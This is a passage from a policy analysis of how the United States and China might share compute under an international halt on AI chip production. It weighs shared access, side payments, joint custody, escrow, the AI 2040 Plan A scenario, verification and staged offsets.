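Wenger doesn't say how the two countries would share the gigawatts, and almost any ratio could result, depending on the split. Suppose the limit allows 10 new units of compute. Dividing them in proportion to existing stocks would leave the ratio at 10 to 1, while dividing them equally would bring it to 2.5 to 1. Equal gigawatts would also give the countries unequal compute, because their chips differ. If Chinese chips did, for illustration, a third as much arithmetic per watt as American ones, the equal split would produce a ratio of about 5.6 to 1.

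He does suggest that other nations could build more so that they can credibly serve their own populations. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask why this principle should apply to everybody except China. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so even parity between the two countries would leave Americans with about four times as much compute per person.

CSIS and the Carnegie Endowment would give different advice about how hard to fight over these shares. CSIS counted 14.3 million accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China, about 3 to 1 before adjusting for performance, but considers national totals the wrong measure. It argues that China could match American capabilities without parity in chips, if a single laboratory had enough of them in one place. The Carnegie Endowment regards the national total as an advantage that compounds, because more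 chips mean better products, more revenue and more money for research. A halt would weaken that compounding, because revenue could no longer buy new chips, though it could still pay for researchers and existing hardware.

If CSIS is right, Beijing could get much of what it wants by pooling the chips it already has, and a ratio of 5 to 1 might be enough. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predict that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. That would rule out 5 to 1 or even 2 to 1 in an agreement with no end date, but perhaps not 10 to 1 for three years if the treaty set a narrower ratio afterwards.

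## Proposals for shared access, side payments and pressure

Beijing would presumably sign an agreement to halt chip production if it expected to do better inside the agreement than outside it. If Washington will not give China chips, it could still let China use them or offer it something else in return. It could also make refusing the halt worse for China.

### Using chips without owning them

Under shared access, China would get guaranteed time on data centres it does not own, or guaranteed use of the leading models. Suppose again that the United States has 10 units of compute and China 1. If American owners set aside 2.7 units for Chinese users, the ratio of compute in use would be 2 to 1, the same as if the chips themselves moved. That hardware would cost about $100 billion at Blackwell prices, or $20 billion a year over a five-year life, before power and staff. Washington could give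 the time away, sell it at cost, or only promise that nobody will cut it off. Even the promise would be worth something to Chinese companies, since the November rules have put their leases in Malaysia at risk.

The Americans would want to know that Chinese users were not training a forbidden model, and the Chinese would want to know that nobody was reading their data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes tools that could help with both. One is to put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones out of it. A slow connection can carry the text a finished model produces, but not the constant exchange of updates a large training run needs. Another is a sealed mode, already available on Nvidia chips, that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. The paper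 discusses this mode for testing models, but it would also suit a shared data centre.

They doubt that today's chips could withstand a determined government, and they think most of the methods they survey need years of research. Inspectors with physical access could fill some of the gaps. A hastily agreed halt would probably have to start with crude arrangements, such as putting Chinese users on separate racks with slow connections, monitored by inspectors from both sides.

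If the US gave China access to its models over the internet, their owners could withdraw them at any time. If China received copies instead, nobody could take them back or enforce their safeguards. American politicians would probably find it easiest to offer older models. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months on average, so a year-old American model is worth little while development continues, but it would be worth much more during a pause. If each American model went to China a year after its release, China would have the last of them one year into the pause, whereas making up a tenfold shortage of chips through better methods alone could take about two years. China would still be able to run only about a tenth as many copies as the US.

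### Side payments

Benefit sharing covers everything else Washington could offer, mainly money, technology and market access. The initial payments to replace Chinese chipmakers' lost revenue look affordable, since Huawei expects only about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, but they would have to grow with the market China expected to have. Congress would also have to vote for them while American chipmakers were losing far more.

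Payments would also fail to provide much of what Beijing wants, which is an assured supply of chips, and yearly payments from Washington would themselves be far from assured. Unlike grants from the Multilateral Fund, they would pay factories to stand idle. Market access has better prospects because it would cost the US Treasury little. Washington could take Chinese companies off sanctions lists and also let them order phone and car processors from TSMC, which would still be valuable to them during a halt on accelerators.

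Inspections could also count as an American concession, since they would fall mostly on the United States. If the United States held 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and China 8 per cent, inspectors would have to account for ten American chips for every Chinese one, and American companies would have to open far more buildings to foreigners. China could fairly say that it was asking for more access because the United States had more chips to hide. Scher and Thiergart note that concentration makes monitoring easier, because fewer governments have to take part.

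### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes a more permanent exchange of access for restraint in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would check that countries regulate their most advanced AI developers and would promote research, access and the sharing of benefits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and promotes civil nuclear power. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would enforce the agency's standards by allowing only countries that met them to import state-of-the-art chips. Officials would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and, later, controls built into the chips.

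Belfield thinks the nuclear model suits chips because so few companies make them. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

The proposal's weakness under a production halt is that countries would join to get new chips, and there would be none. The agency would have to offer time on existing machines instead, so some of their owners would have to give up that time.

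The scheme would also create a hierarchy. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs in a joint project, and agreements with adversaries would come in the last phase. Belfield concedes that critics of the nuclear treaty object to this kind of hierarchy. But China is one of the five states that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so its membership is little evidence of whether it would accept a lower place. Beijing would find the agency much easier to join if it helped to run it from the start.

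### When the other side can switch it off

The main objection to shared access is that the owner can end it. If an agreement fails, a government keeps the chips it owns on its own soil, but a renter loses access. China recently saw this risk when US rules reached the chips it rents in Malaysia, even though those chips are in a third country.

Ownership is somewhat less secure than this suggests, since chips last only a few years and nobody could replace them during a halt. A promise of 27 per cent of America's working chips might hold its value better than a one-off transfer, because the share would apply to whatever was still running. But China would lose that benefit if Washington broke the promise.

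One way negotiators could make the promise harder to break is joint custody, under which chips would run only while both governments agreed. Plan A would do this on a very large scale. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, describes how American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If Washington shut out Chinese users, Beijing could stop sending the messages. But it could also stop them over Taiwan or a tariff, so American companies would hate the idea.

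Forethought doubts that governments would use such a power even when they had good reason to. A government that caught its rival cheating could shut down the rival's data centres only by losing its own. The economic damage would be immediate and enormous, so the government might prefer to join the race. Forethought also fears that a few days of hesitation could be too long if the cheater was already using AI to improve AI. The threat would be more believable if only a small part of the stock were in joint custody, because carrying it out would do less economic damage.

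Putting the chips in a third country is meant to keep them out of reach of both their owners and their users. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats the proposed hosts, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations rather than governments with their own interests. He adds that exposed data centres invite seizure or sabotage, and that a false alarm could trigger their destruction. These objections apply most strongly to Plan A, under which each side deliberately makes its main data centres easy for the other to destroy. A few shared sites in Singapore or Switzerland would be less valuable targets, but the host would need a written American promise not to apply export law to them.

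Escrow would add a rule about who gets the chips if the agreement fails. A neutral body would run them for Chinese users as long as both sides complied. If the United States cheated, the chips would go to China, and if China cheated, they would return to their American owners. No published proposal for a halt seems to contain such a clause. The table shows the US-to-China ratio for each way of handling the 2.7 units.

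| Who controls the 2.7 units | While both comply | After the US cheats | After China cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| China owns them | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Chinese users rent them in the US | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Joint custody, and one side switches them off | 2 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 |
| Escrow | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Only escrow punishes whichever side breaks the agreement. With ownership, China keeps its gain even if it cheats, and with renting, the United States gets everything back even if the United States cheats. But the neutral body would have to decide who had cheated, probably on disputed evidence and within days, and then deliver several million chips to one great power against the wishes of the other. It is hard to think of an institution that has done anything similar. Escrow would probably work better with a modest quantity of chips and with breaches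 defined in advance that inspectors could confirm quickly, such as their expulsion from a data centre.

### Plan A: equality through growth

Plan A goes furthest towards equality, by building more chips instead of sharing the existing ones. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the plan as a story. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, companies would have built it in 2030. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

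Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the project, describes a plan for the US and Chinese governments to jointly control the supply of new chips. Chipmakers would sell only to licensed customers, and both governments would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. Everyone in the world could use the resulting systems. In return for following the rules, other countries would get data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth that AI creates.

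In Forethought's scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040. Before the deal, the United States has 80 per cent of it, China 8 per cent and everybody else 12 per cent. In 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 per cent, which seem to be outcomes of the scenario rather than treaty quotas. The American lead over China falls from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, although nobody gives up any chips. If the world starts with 100 units, the United States goes from 80 to about 350,000 and China from 8 to about 200,000.

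With that much growth, the starting stock hardly matters. Under a production halt, the starting stock is the whole stock, so any offset must come out of somebody's existing share. Plan A is therefore a good example of how to avoid lock-in, but its method can't be used under a halt.

The contributor argues that Chinese leaders have reason to sign because they share the American worry that AI is moving too fast and disrupting society, and cannot rule out that it threatens everyone's survival. The contributor adds that they are losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". This last reason applies to Plan A but not to a production halt, which would preserve the gap.

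The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation and says it is "plausible enough to aim for", but does not seem to have published a probability that the two governments would agree. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists failure of the initial treaty as a possible roadblock and says its authors are not fully confident that the plan is politically feasible. The story assumes that the American government makes only good choices, while other governments are supposed to behave realistically. It therefore tests whether Beijing would accept a generous offer, but not whether Washington would make one. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the story to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

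A more serious problem, according to Forethought, is that the chips that would bring China close to equality would also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040. These numbers rest on one group's estimate of a process that nobody has observed, and shortages of something other than compute might slow it a great deal.

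Forethought's alternative is close to a production halt. Governments would ban new compute and new fabs and let AI improve slowly through better software. Forethought leans towards trying this first because governments could later allow more chips, but would struggle to persuade anybody to destroy existing ones. It concedes that extra compute has a safety benefit, since developers with plenty of it can use large models whose reasoning people can read. Another drawback of the proposal is that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

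Forethought also objects that Plan A strengthens China. If the deal broke down and a race began, China would have far more compute than it has now, along with all of the published research. Forethought would prefer a version that does more to preserve the current balance. Lock-in, Beijing's main objection to a production halt, is therefore part of the appeal for some of the halt's Western supporters. An offset generous enough to satisfy China would remove that appeal.

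Hidden chips would matter more under a halt than under Plan A, where they would soon become a tiny share of a growing total. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If each side hid the other 1.5 per cent, China would have about 54,000 H100 equivalents in secret and the United States about 540,000, assuming China has 3.6 million in total and the United States ten times as many. Under a halt, the hidden chips would remain 1.5 per cent of the total until they wore out. At 40 per cent utilisation, the American ones could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 54 days and the Chinese ones in nearly 18 months. The same inspection standard for both countries would therefore favour the United States, and China could ask for stricter inspections there as a condition of agreeing.

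Plan A has another gap that would affect any scheme for sharing control of chips. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor chips and how they could destroy them, but includes almost nothing about how they would decide which uses to allow. If Beijing and Washington disagreed about a particular model, they would have no procedure for settling it short of switching off each other's data centres. Shared access would often cause such disputes, for example over whether a Chinese company could use an American cluster for drug discovery or military logistics.

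### Pressure and leverage

Goldstein and Salib's prediction about second place implies that China would demand a lot in return for its consent. They think the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal, rather than simply meet those demands. Throttling presumably means restricting China's supply of compute. The title of their article, published in October 2026, suggests an exchange in which Washington refrains from throttling and China agrees to pace its development.

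The threat would work by worsening China's prospects without a deal. To China, a freeze at 6 to 1 would look better than the 12 to 1 that Rhodium Group expects in 2027 under strict enforcement, but worse than the 5 to 1 it expects by 2030 if Chinese production is strong. The threat is therefore strongest in the next year or two, and a Chinese government that is confident in its fabs might decide to wait it out.

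The effect of US pressure also depends on which supplies Washington threatens to restrict. Beijing's conduct over the H200 suggests that it can accept fewer foreign chips if that helps its own industry. Tighter limits on the DUV machines that SMIC buys would hurt the fabs, which Beijing seems to value most, and could lower the value of what China would give up in a halt. They would also look most like the containment that Chinese officials complain about.

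Some Americans defend export controls as a source of leverage for later talks, even without a specific threat. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the US lead over China in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, arguing that this would buy more time to manage risks and increase American leverage in international negotiations. They also recommend work on verification and diplomacy, so that governments have the option of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that strong controls and very strong protection against model theft might make an agreement unnecessary for a while, because the US government could slow frontier AI development through domestic law.

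A wider lead puts more pressure on China, but it also increases the number of chips the United States would have to give up in offsets. If the United States has built the ratio up to 20 to 1, with 20 units against 1, it needs to transfer 6 units to China to reach 2 to 1, compared with 2.7 units if it starts from 10 to 1. While the lead grows, American companies can also build businesses on those chips.

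China can apply pressure as well. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* examines the Trump administration's 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. The administration presented the sales as a bargaining chip, but Rhodium Group also saw the decision as an implicit admission that China can coerce the US through licences for critical raw materials and anti-monopoly investigations. If Washington throttled chip supplies again, China might retaliate by disrupting US supply chains.

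Threats also work only if the threatened side believes that complying will end them. Washington has justified its controls on national security grounds, not as a way to obtain a pause, so Beijing might expect them to continue after it had closed its production lines. Some of the distrust predates the controls. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion column, the writer recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took over a decade to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single remark reported secondhand, but it fits the doubts that Chinese participants expressed in Shanghai.

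Washington imposed the November rules without asking for a pause, so it can no longer threaten to impose them, but it can offer to lift them in exchange for one. An offer to restore something China recently had is probably easier for Beijing to accept in public than a deal signed under an ultimatum.

### Before the deal or under it

If China would sign partly because it is losing, equalising chip supplies before an agreement would remove one of its reasons to sign. With half of America's compute and growing fabs, China might prefer to race. This is a good argument against large concessions in advance, such as unlimited sales of Blackwell chips as a gesture of goodwill. The argument is weaker against small advance concessions that would show whether Washington keeps its word, and it does not apply to offsets provided by the treaty itself.

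Delivering the offsets in stages would preserve China's incentive to comply. Negotiators would write the stages into the treaty and tie each to a step by China, such as declaring its data centres, admitting inspectors to SMIC or closing the Ascend lines. Scher and colleagues already propose phasing in their full agreement, though they don't attach offsets to the stages.

The size of each instalment matters because equal instalments would not narrow the ratio equally. If China received 2.7 units in three yearly instalments of 0.9, the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 to about 4.8 to 1 after the first, 2.9 to 1 after the second and 2 to 1 after the third. Since most of the narrowing would come in the first year, American negotiators would want a small first instalment, so that China still had plenty to lose.

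China would want the United States to deliver early, because much of China's own loss would come early. Engineers at Huawei and CXMT would start to leave soon after the production lines closed, and their know-how would be hard to recover if the United States stopped delivering in the second year. Beijing could also reasonably doubt that later instalments would arrive. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal little more than two years after it took effect, and Astral Codex Ten cites that deal as a precedent for how quickly such agreements fail.

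One compromise is to phase in China's obligations as well. SMIC could stop making accelerators one production line at a time as access to American data centres grew, and Huawei could keep a small pilot line open, under inspection, until the last instalment. That would weaken the halt at first, but Chinese output is a few per cent of Nvidia's, so the extra chips would add little to the world's stock.

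Once the last instalment arrives, the offset gives China no further reason to comply. Shared access avoids this problem because China would keep receiving it without ever owning the chips. Washington's ability to cut off access is a weakness of the arrangement, but it would also give Washington some reason to trust the deal. A package might therefore start with access, which the United States could withdraw if China cheated, and turn some of it into ownership after several years of compliance. The chips would be old by then, so the promise would have to cover a share of whatever chips still worked, or of the first new ones when the halt ended.
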